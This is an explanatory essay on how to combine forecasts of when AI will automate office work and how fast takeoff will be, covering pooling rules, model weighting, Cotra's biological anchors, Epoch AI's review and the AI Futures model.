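Many timeline questions have the form "will it arrive by year *t*?". For any single year, the geometric mean of odds is the logarithmic pool, because the event is yes-or-no. Applying it to each year and joining the results does not give a logarithmic pool of the full forecasts. Allard and colleagues show that pooling odds and pooling probabilities are equivalent only when there are two possible outcomes, and an arrival date has many. The problem is easy to miss because the combined curve never falls and ends at the right value.

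This example uses two invented forecasts of when AI will be able to do office work, one early and one late, over three periods that matter for the retraining programme. The last two columns assume that it is the start of 2029 and AI still can't do the work. They show the probability that it will be able to by the end of 2035, depending on whether the official pools the forecasts before or after removing the period that has passed.

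| | By end of 2028 | 2029–2035 | Later or never | By 2035, pooled then updated | By 2035, updated then pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | – |
| Late forecaster | 10% | 30% | 60% | – | – |
| Linear pool | 35% | 30% | 35% | 46% | 54% |
| Logarithmic pool over the three periods | 31% | 38% | 31% | 55% | 55% |
| Odds pooled year by year | 29% | 42% | 29% | 59% | 55% |

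Everyone agrees on how to interpret the evidence that AI has not yet arrived, so the logarithmic pool gives 55% whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling. Pooling the odds year by year gives different results depending on the order. The pooled odds for 2035 depend on each forecaster's total probability up to that year, including the years before 2029. When those years pass without AI arriving, the early forecaster has to remove 60 points and the late one only 10, but the pooled curve lacks the information needed to make these adjustments separately. The gap grows with more extreme forecasts. If the early forecaster had assigned 90%, 9% and 1% to the three periods, and the late one the reverse, the official would get 70% from updating the pooled curve and 49% from pooling the updated forecasts.

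The safest course is to keep the individual forecasts and pool them again each year. The linear pool still gives two answers, 46% and 54%, depending on whether the early forecaster loses weight for having given 60% to something that didn't happen. The 46% includes that penalty, while the 54% returns both forecasters to equal weight.

Meteorologists face the same problem with events that are less far off. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of simulations to forecast the first hard freeze of the autumn in Norway and nearby regions. One of its methods transforms each CDF, averages the transformed values and converts back, much like averaging the odds year by year, but with adjustable parameters for shift and spread. Another combines hazards, where a hazard is the chance that the event happens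 in a given period if it hasn't happened before. With equal weights, the combined hazard is the number of simulations from both sets in which the event happens in that period, divided by the number in which it hadn't happened before the period began.

With 100 simulated dates from each of the official's two forecasters, the hazard up to the end of 2028 is 70/200, or 35%. For 2029 to 2035 it is 60/130, or 46%. These are the linear pool's figures, and they already include the penalty for the early forecaster, who has only 40 dates left after 2028 while the other has 90. The method also works for models of AI progress whose runs stop too soon. A run that ends in 2040 without reaching the milestone counts as "still to come" until 2040 and then drops out, so the modeller doesn't have to discard it or invent a date for it.

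### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Averaging two calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated one that is too close to 50%. Suppose half of a long series of yes-or-no questions turn out yes. One forecaster knows only this and always says 50%. Another has studied each question and says either 90% or 10%, and is right about the frequencies. Both are calibrated. When the second forecaster says 90%, the average is 70%, but 90% of those events happen.

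Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and less sharp than it should be, as long as more than one forecast has a positive weight. Pooling the odds only partly fixes this. In this example it gives 75%, which is better than 70% but still far from 90%. Some analysts therefore move pooled probabilities further towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing.

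A whole distribution is underconfident when it is too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, measure this using the value of the forecast CDF at the date the event happened. Over many calibrated forecasts, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If they bunch in the middle, the distributions were too wide. Linear pools of calibrated forecasts bunch in this way because the variance of a linear pool is the average variance of the forecasts plus the variance of their means. For the bell curves around 2030 and 2040, that is 9 + 25 = 34, nearly four times the variance of either curve. In FRI's panel, disagreement between experts makes up about half of the total variation, so a linear pool has about twice the variance of a typical member's forecast.

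The extra width is useful if the forecasters' own distributions are too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why the linear pool has done well in practice. With enough past cases, an analyst can also correct the width. Ranjan and Gneiting do this by passing the pooled probability through the CDF of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 leaves the probability unchanged, while setting both to 2 turns a probability *x* into 3x² − 2x³, so 70% becomes 78% and 30% becomes 22%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes a Bayesian version that substantially outperformed the linear pool in simulations and practical examples.

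Cunen and colleagues can estimate such parameters because the first frost comes every year in each of 103 places. AGI will arrive only once, and by then nobody will need the forecast. To sharpen a linear pool before then, an official has to judge whether AI forecasters are on the whole too sure or too unsure. If she has no view, it's better to leave the pool as it is.

### The dispute over a default rule

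Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, argued in 2021 that people should use the geometric mean of odds by default. He cited its record on real questions, its external Bayesianity and its sensitivity to extreme forecasts. He instead recommended the mean of probabilities for models whose assumptions exclude one another, and the median when the forecasts include badly calibrated outliers that can't be removed. Epoch AI has used both the geometric mean of odds and the mean of probabilities in one analysis.

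*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. Besides the failure to add up, its main argument is that averaging probabilities is correct in a common situation. Suppose one of several experts has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and you can't tell which is which. If you knew who the good expert was, you should adopt that expert's probability. Since you don't, your probability should be the average of all of theirs. The post also points out that a very low probability need not reflect much knowledge. An expert who believes a coin is fair gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a chance of about one in a million, while an expert who gives one sequence 10% is claiming special knowledge. And because log odds have no limits, a single careless forecaster can shift their average by any amount.

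A commenter proposed rescaling the three 32.5% figures to a third each so that they add up to 100%. The post's author replied that an event's probability would then rise merely because someone had also asked about the alternatives. I find no good answer to that objection if the rule is applied to separate yes-or-no questions. A logarithmic pool over all the possible dates avoids the problem, but only if everyone agrees in advance on the list of outcomes.

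Two cases in the comments show that the forecasts alone don't determine which average is better. In the first, nine people give a lottery ticket one chance in 100 million of winning and a tenth gives it 10%. The mean is 1%, which would make the ticket a very good bet, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, which is more plausible. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people calculate the chance of a random match and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 10%. The forecasts are the same as for the lottery ticket, but this time the mean is much closer to the truth.

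More generally, Allard and colleagues describe a linear pool as a two-step lottery that picks a source at random and then draws an outcome from that source's distribution. Multiplying probabilities suits sources that provide different information about the same object, such as a rock sample and a seismic survey of the same ground. In their simulations of such sources, the logarithmic pool predicted best and the linear pool worst. Some AI forecasters have different evidence because they have seen different companies' internal results. Others hold rival theories about whether AI research can speed itself up, and if one theory implies 2030 and the other 2040, it would be strange to settle on 2035. Most of the long-standing disagreement about AI timelines seems to be between rival theories, so the linear pool is the better starting point for the official.

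The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds hardly matters for many of the years in a forecast. The Metaculus forecast of early 2025 put the chance of general AI by April 2038 at 75%, and FRI's experts put the unconditional chance of their version by 2039 at about 20%. If a forecaster treats these as forecasts of the same event by the same date, which they aren't quite, the mean is 47.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 46.4%. The two rules diverge near 0% and 100%, so the choice matters most for the chance of a very early arrival.

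### The Metaculus comparison

Participants in this debate tested the rules in 2021 on 856 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean of probabilities 0.122. On the 330 later questions, the scores were 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094.

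This order is surprising because the Brier score seems to favour the mean. Whatever the outcome, the mean's Brier score is better than the forecasters' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden explain that the logarithmic pool has the same kind of guarantee for log loss. But these guarantees only compare a pooled forecast with the forecasters' average score, so another rule can still do better on real questions.

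The comparison is weaker evidence about AI timelines than its size suggests, because its questions had all resolved within a few years and it scored single probabilities, not distributions over decades. It also reflected the habits of one crowd. In a closely related test on 847 questions, the geometric mean of probabilities scored slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, although it gives inconsistent answers if one swaps "yes" and "no". It gives lower probabilities, which may have helped because Metaculus users at the time tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

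That test also shows that the averaging rule mattered less than half as much as the extra weight on recent forecasts. Without that weight, the score of the geometric mean of odds worsened from 0.116 to 0.130 and that of the mean from 0.122 to 0.138. The weights would also matter more than the rule for the official's own forecasts. For the end of 2028, the linear and logarithmic pools of her early and late forecasters gave 35% and 31%. Adding another person who agrees with the early forecaster raises these to 43% and 41%.

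## Weighting explicit models by the credibility of their assumptions

If forecasters disagree mainly because they hold rival theories, the official has to decide how strongly she believes each theory. This is easiest with explicit models, because modellers write their assumptions down. Bayesian model averaging uses the strength of her belief in each set of assumptions as that model's weight in a linear pool, and gives a rule for updating the weights when new evidence comes in.

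### From total probability to weights

Let M₁, …, Mₙ be sets of assumptions, exactly one of which is true. By the law of total probability,

P(T ≤ t) = P(M₁) × P(T ≤ t | M₁) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(T ≤ t | Mₙ).

Each P(T ≤ t | Mᵢ) is the CDF that a model produces from its assumptions, so averaging them with weights wᵢ = P(Mᵢ) is the linear pool again. Each weight is the probability that the model's assumptions hold, not how carefully the model was built or how detailed it is.

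The formula requires mutually exclusive assumptions, but people often apply it to models that describe different routes to AI. Suppose one model gives a 47% chance of AI by 2050 from training on ever larger computers, and another gives a 25% chance from copying a human brain in software. Researchers can pursue both routes, and the official cares about whichever succeeds first. Adding a second route can't reduce the chance of success below 47%, so the equally weighted average of 36% is too low. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one has succeeded by 2050 is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75 = 60%.

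When data *D* come in, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

P(Mᵢ | D) ∝ P(Mᵢ) × P(D | Mᵢ).

A model gains weight if it gave the data a higher probability than other models did. Its weight can therefore depend heavily on an assumption that barely affects its predictions. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model whose one unknown input probably lies between −1 and 1. If the modeller widens the initial bell curve for that input from a standard deviation of 10 to 100, the model's predictions after updating on the data hardly change, but its weight falls by a factor of about ten, because the wider curve spreads its probability over many values that the data then rule out.

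### What years without arrival do to the weights

Two hypothetical models start with equal weights. One gives a 40% chance that AI can do most office work by the end of 2030, and the other gives 5%. If AI can't do it by then, the update multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave that outcome, 60% for the first and 95% for the second. The products are 0.300 and 0.475, and dividing each by their sum, 0.775, gives new weights of 0.39 and 0.61.

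If the official keeps her original linear pool and removes the years that have passed, the weights change automatically, as with her early and late forecasters.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a whole forecast on this kind of updating for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. He imagined someone who had known since 1956, when AI research began, only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI had not arrived. In the simplest version each year is a trial. If the first trial has a chance of 1/γ and *n* trials have failed, the chance of success within the next *m* is

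m / (γ + n + m − 1).

With γ = 300 and 64 failures up to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule of succession is equivalent to setting γ = 2, which gives 20%. Davidson rejects this rule because it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year.

Nobody knows the right γ, so he mixes several. Someone might start with equal weights on γ = 100 and γ = 1,000, which imply chances of 39% and 6% that AGI would have arrived by 2020. These chances are close to those of the two invented models above, so updating on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020 again changes the weights, to 39% on γ = 100 and 61% on γ = 1,000. This lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%.

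Davidson's central forecast gives 30% of the initial weight to each of three models, which measure trials in years, researchers' time and computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. After updating on the failures so far, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, and other settings he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%. The weight on AGI being impossible can only rise as long as AGI doesn't arrive. If it starts at 20% alongside a model with γ = 300, it reaches 23% by 2020, but alongside a model with γ = 10 it reaches 67%. Davidson thinks such a large jump is implausible and takes it as a reason to avoid small values of γ.

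Davidson also calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%. Most of the fall comes from losing five of the sixteen years. Even so, the drop is odd, because AI improved enormously in those five years. The forecast doesn't reflect that improvement because Davidson left out all evidence about what AI systems can do. He offers it only as a starting point for people who will add that evidence.

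The official should also update her weights on evidence of AI progress. Suppose that by 2030, when the early model has a weight of 0.39 and the late model 0.61, AI can finish month-long software projects unaided. If the early model had given this an 80% chance, assuming no arrival, and the late model 20% (these percentages are also invented), the weights become 0.72 and 0.28. The early model now has more weight than at the start, even though the arrival it gave a fairly high probability didn't happen. Anyone who updates only on non-arrival will drift towards late dates however fast AI is improving.

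### When the right model is not on the list

Model averaging also assumes that one of the models is true, which statisticians call the M-closed case. In the M-open case, the true model is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down. AI timelines surely belong to the M-open case. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that standard software for model averaging assumes the M-closed case by default.

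Yao and colleagues use a simple example to show what goes wrong with model averaging. The data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the analyst has eight candidate curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so none is right. After 100 observations with an average of 3.4, the odds for the curve at 3 against the curve at 4 are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, although 4 is only slightly further from 3.4. As more data come in, the weight on the curve at 3 approaches 1, even though that curve is false.

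Stacking chooses weights by how well the mixture predicts. For each observation y, the analyst fits every model to all the other observations and records the density pᵢ(y) that model *i* then gives to the one left out. The stacking weights are those that maximise the sum over all observations of

ln[w₁p₁(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y)].

In the example, the weights settle at roughly 60% for the curve at 3 and 40% for the curve at 4. The mixture is still not the true curve, but it predicts better than either component. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for choosing predictions by this kind of cross-validation when the true model isn't available.

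The two methods also treat duplicates differently. After 15 observations averaging 3.4, the curve at 3 is about 4.5 times as credible as the curve at 4. If the analyst lists the curve at 4 five times and gives every entry the same initial weight, the copies together outweigh the curve at 3 under model averaging. Stacking would still produce the same mixture. Five versions of one research group's model are close to being five copies, so if the official uses model averaging, she should decide on one weight for the group and divide it among the versions.

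A forecaster can't use stacking on arrival dates, because AI will reach the milestone only once and Yao and colleagues find stacking unstable when there are few outcomes. If the models predict yearly benchmark scores, she could stack them on those, but the mixture that best predicts next year's scores may not best predict when office work will end. She will therefore have to set the weights largely by judgement.

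### The assumption that all the anchors shared

A well-known forecast shows how much a missing possibility can matter. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She needed to know how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020, and used the human brain and its evolution as guides. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists her hypotheses with their typical values and weights:

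| Training requires about as much computation as | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain performs while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
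| All animals with neurons performed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these suggest | – | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Biological Anchors*, lists weights of 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long one. Model averaging is appropriate here because only one amount of computation can be right. The last row covers the case in which the others are all too low. Combined with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, the mixture gave a median of 2052.

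The weights given to the anchors turned out to matter little, although critics found the anchors themselves strange. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the dates. The error was in the forecast of how fast usable computation would grow. Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, counting better algorithms, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Most of the gap came from the efficiency of algorithms, which she expected to rise by 30% a year but which rose by about 200%.

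Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, which is 11.5 powers of ten below the medium-horizon anchor. Constant growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 21 years, and 10.7 times a year would close it in 11. By comparison, switching from the medium to the short horizon shortens that time by less than five years, even at the slower rate.

Every row of the table relied on the same growth forecast, so Cotra could not have expressed doubt about that forecast by changing the weights on the rows. She would have needed fast and slow versions of each row. The retrospective quotes nearly the same criticism from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research: the model treated key growth rates as single numbers when they should have been distributions. The model gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as those that many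 forecasters now consider most likely. The median in Davidson's 2023 extension of the model was originally 2043, and is about 2030 with the corrected growth rates.

### Epoch AI's review of the models

Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight five models and five judgemental forecasts for a literature review of forecasts made up to January 2023. The models are Cotra's, Davidson's, one that extrapolates the rate of past discoveries, one based on copying a brain in software, and one based on how often the world economy has changed its mode of growth. The judgemental forecasts include those of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, and Holden Karnofsky, who was then the head of Open Philanthropy.

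| Forecast of transformative or general AI | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Past discoveries | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Copying a brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Changes in economic growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
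| **Models, linear pool** | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| **Judgements, geometric mean of odds** | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch pooled the models linearly based on the law of total probability, using each weight to represent the credibility of a model's assumptions. It pooled the forecasters' judgements by their odds because each forecaster had already tried to take everything into account.

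The judgements' figure for 2050 is easy to reproduce. Their weighted average log odds are 0.29, which is 57%, and a plain weighted average of the probabilities also gives 57%. The models' figure is harder. The weights and probabilities in the table give

0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 + 0.16 × 8 = 28.9%,

and Epoch has 27%. The same sum gives 6.3% for 2030, where Epoch has 8%, and 51% for 2100, where it has 54%. Rounding can't explain the 2030 figure, because 8% is also the highest of the five numbers that went into the average. (Nor do the weights quite match. The eight answers for biological anchors average 0.52, which would move the 2050 figure further away, to nearly 30%.)

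The likely cause is that Epoch fitted a gamma curve to each model's figures and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve is a poor fit for biological anchors, which has half of the weight. Counted from 2022, a curve with *k* = 1 and θ = 49 years gives 15% by 2030, 44% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, against 8%, 47% and 78% in the table. The curve is too high for 2030 and 2100 and too low for 2050, and Epoch's averages are off in the same directions. Epoch's own fitted curve may differ somewhat.

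The choice of who sets the weights matters more than an error of two percentage points. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave it 0.83, and using their weights would put the probability for 2050 at 16% and 41% respectively. Epoch warns that the choice of averaging rule matters even more than the weights, but it matters less for the 2050 probability, which is 24% under the geometric mean of odds. The median of 2089 is particularly sensitive to small changes in the pooled curve. The curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2050 and 2100, so raising or lowering it by five points moves the median by about nine years.

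It's also doubtful that the weights are probabilities of rival assumptions. Davidson's forecast is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the methods of AI research, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's the way two different estimates of the same quantity would. A Bayesian would update Davidson's curve on the evidence about computing power and would then have no reason to average the two forecasts. The brain-copying model describes another route to advanced AI.

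Epoch asked its staff how likely each model was to be essentially accurate and rescaled the answers to add up to one. Suppose someone thinks biological anchors has a 10% chance of being accurate and the other four models have a combined 10% chance. Rescaling raises the 10% for biological anchors to 50% and discards the 80% chance that all five models are wrong. Epoch asks readers not to take the weights as exact credences and says they need not reflect anyone's overall view.

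These forecasts are now outdated. Metaculus had moved from 2039 to 2033 by February 2026, and more recent models start from measurements of AI systems rather than the brain. The AI Futures Project still uses weights. In its August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), each author weights three methods of anchoring the date of the Automated Coder. One is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, and another on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three feed into one larger model, so weighting them can't account for an error in the parts of the model they share.

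### When a judgement already contains the model

Epoch kept its two pools separate. Averaging their 2050 figures of 27% and 57% into a single 42% would count some of the models twice.

Cotra appears in both halves of the table, once for her 2020 model and once for her personal forecast. According to *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, the model's results were roughly close to her overall view in 2020, so averaging the two then would have counted one forecast twice. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. Weighting the 2020 model alongside her newer forecast pulls the average back towards dates she had abandoned. Epoch staff who gave the model a high weight tended to compound this by giving her personal forecast a high weight too. The person who gave the model 0.83 gave her forecast 0.47.

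The other judgements aren't independent of the model either. In *Forecasting transformative AI the biological anchors method in a nutshell*, Karnofsky calls it the forecast he finds most informative. Metaculus once had a median of 2052, the same as Cotra's report, and Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the Metaculus forecasters could have read the report. The 2016 survey of AI researchers came too early to have used the report.

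To illustrate the size of the problem with invented shares, suppose that biological anchors accounts for all of Cotra's personal forecast, half of Karnofsky's, and a quarter each of Metaculus's and Samotsvety's. If the official gives each pool half of the total weight, she will think she has given biological anchors 25%, but its real influence is about 44%.

In the extreme case a forecaster has absorbed a model completely and correctly. Then, writing *J* for the judgement and *M* for the model's forecast,

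P(T | J, M) = P(T | J),

and the model adds nothing once she has the judgement. A forecaster who has read a model but misunderstood it, or given it too little weight, leaves something for the official to add. She can seldom tell how much, since few people say what they would have forecast without a particular model.

Deleting biological anchors from the list of models means reassigning its weight. Using the figures in the table, an equal average of the two pools gives 43% for 2050. Giving the deleted weight to the four remaining models lowers the average to 34%, because those models mostly imply that AI will arrive after 2100. Giving it to the judgements raises the average to 45%. The second choice makes more sense if the judgements already include the deleted model's evidence. But Karnofsky drew on several of the other models too, and if the rest of the forecasters also weighed them properly,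 none of the five should get a separate weight and the official should use 57%.

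## Combining forecasts of takeoff speed with forecasts of arrival

The official can't work out how much time she will have to react from an arrival date alone. If AI can do a fifth of office tasks in 2029 and nearly all of them in 2030, she has one year to adapt her retraining programme. If AI can't do nearly all of them until 2040, she has eleven years. She therefore needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of arrival date and takeoff speed.

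Arrival date and takeoff speed need a joint distribution because they aren't independent. Beliefs about how far AI can automate AI research affect both. Someone who expects AI to take over much of that research soon will expect progress to accelerate and the milestone to arrive early. They will usually also expect the acceleration to continue afterwards, which means a fast takeoff.

### An example with two forecasters

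Suppose forecaster A gives 80% to early arrival and 70% to a fast takeoff, while forecaster B gives 20% and 10%. Each treats the two as independent, so A's probability of both is 56% and B's is 2%. With equal weights, the official can combine them in three ways:

| | Early and fast | Early and slow | Late and fast | Late and slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 56% | 24% | 14% | 6% |
| Forecaster B | 2% | 18% | 8% | 72% |
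| Linear pool | 29% | 21% | 11% | 39% |
| Logarithmic pool | 17% | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| Date and speed averaged separately, then multiplied | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The linear pool gives 50% to early arrival and 40% to a fast takeoff. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 20%, but the pool gives 29%. Early arrival is therefore evidence of a fast takeoff in the pool, although neither forecaster thinks so, because it would make A more credible. A's weight would rise from 50% to 80%, and the probability of a fast takeoff would rise to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. After a late arrival it would be 22%. In the logarithmic pool, the probability of a fast takeoff is 34% whatever the arrival date, because multiplying two forecasts in which date and speed are independent produces a forecast in which they are also independent.

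As before, the linear pool suits forecasters with rival theories, for instance that AI will soon run AI research by itself, or that it will always be limited by the supply of people and chips. Early arrival is then evidence for A's theory, and so for a fast takeoff. The logarithmic pool's 17% suits forecasters who share a theory but have different evidence, because early arrival then gives no reason to prefer A's evidence about speed. The 20% suits an official who thinks either forecaster could be right about dates and, independently, either could be right about speeds.

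Most of the dispute is about research automation itself, which favours the 29%. Even that may be too low, because A probably shouldn't have treated date and speed as independent. If A thinks a fast takeoff is 80% likely after an early arrival and 30% likely after a late one, A's overall probability of a fast takeoff is still 70%. But A's probability of "early and fast" rises to 64%, and the linear pool's rises to 33%. When the official collects forecasts, she should ask how fast takeoff will be if AI arrives early and how fast it will be if AI arrives late.

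### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's semi-informative priors left out everything about how AI works. By contrast, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he simulated AI research and the wider economy together, in what he called the Full Takeoff Model. Its forecast dates are now out of date because AI progressed faster than he assumed, but later models have a similar structure.

Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His model tracks effective compute, which is the computation in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. One input is the effective compute that AGI requires, with a median of 10^36 operations using the algorithms of 2020. Another is the gap between that and what 20% automation requires. His best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000,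 but he found anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. Other inputs set how quickly investment grows, how much harder research becomes as it advances, and how much the tasks that AI can't do slow everything else.

The length of takeoff is roughly the gap in effective compute divided by the speed of crossing it. If human investment alone raises effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 8 years to cross. Modeling investment more carefully and adding some bottlenecks lengthens this to 12 years. If AI also automates research and the economy as it improves, takeoff shortens to 5 years. Davidson then ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. Conditional on full automation by 2100, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, with 10% of takeoffs shorter than 0.8 years and 10% longer than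 12.5.

The same simulations gave a median AGI date of 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. It presumably used a different version of the inputs, so it is safer to quote the date and takeoff length from the same page.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that date and speed are linked in two opposing ways in the model. If AGI is easy to train, it arrives early, and takeoff is fast because the gap can't be larger than the whole distance left to AGI. The largest training run would also still be using a small share of the world's chips, and companies could raise that share quickly. But suppose the official fixes the difficulty of AGI and varies only the gap. With a wide gap, AI that can do 20% of tasks comes long before AGI and has more time to help with research, so takeoff is slower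 but AGI comes earlier. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years in this way delays AGI by three years, so takeoff begins five years later.

Whether early arrival goes with fast takeoff therefore depends on what the official is most unsure about. Davidson was very unsure how difficult AGI is, and in his simulations easier AGI strongly tends to bring a faster takeoff.

### The AI Futures Model and its updates

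The AI Futures Project's model begins with the automation of coding. The modellers estimate when this will happen by extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, then adjusting for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's own help with research. Next, AI has to match the best human researchers in research taste, which means skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. After that, AI does all the research and may reach superintelligence.

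The speed of this last stage depends heavily on a ratio *b*. It compares the time AI takes to double the speed of research with the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a year and *b* is 0.7, ten doublings take 3.2 years. If *b* is 1.2, they take 26 years. (The model also lets the supply of chips grow, so its slow takeoffs are shorter than that.)

With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, the median *b* is 1.2, but 38% of the simulations have a *b* below 1, and 17% have one below about 0.7, which means a very fast takeoff. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder, a stricter version of the Automated Coder, arrives in 2027, that last share roughly doubles, to 35%.

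Part of this link follows from the equations, since strong automation speeds up research both before and after the milestone. Another part comes from the modellers' assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also improves quickly in research taste. Kokotajlo isn't convinced that the link runs in this direction. He argues that if AI arrives late, enormous numbers of chips will have accumulated, and takeoff could be extremely fast. The official can't settle this by running more simulations, because they would all contain the same assumption.

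Lifland also adjusted the results by judgement. He moved the median arrival from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He raised the probability that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production. These adjustments make arrival later but takeoff faster. Because he made them separately, the adjusted forecasts no longer form a joint distribution. The official could restore a joint distribution by reweighting the simulated histories until they match both adjusted forecasts. That would keep the model's link between date and speed, including the part that Kokotajlo doubts.

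According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's has moved earlier by a similar amount. A LessWrong commenter on the update expects the Automated Coder earlier than Lifland does but TED-AI later. So an earlier date doesn't always come with a faster takeoff, even among people who follow this model closely.

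November's update kept only the simulated histories that fit METR's assessment of Anthropic. Because each history contains its own takeoff, selecting for a high research speed-up has the advantage of changing the takeoff forecast along with the date. To benefit from this, the official would need the selected histories, not just the median dates.

### Whether AI research feeds back on itself

Both models depend on how strongly better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in researchers or chips. With these held fixed, the condition is

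r × e × c > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The second factor, *e*, is the proportional rise in research effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The third, *c*, is how much the index rises as algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take *c* to be 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. The feedback then sustains itself if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimate *e* from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points the index had risen since early 2025. An initial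 1% improvement in algorithms would therefore lead to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, and the effect would die out.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, *r* becomes ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the survey's 9%. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would lower *r*. The fourfold gain is also very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or at most about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. However, the 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current figure is higher and rising.

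In a note about the paper (METR, 2026), two co-authors who work at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

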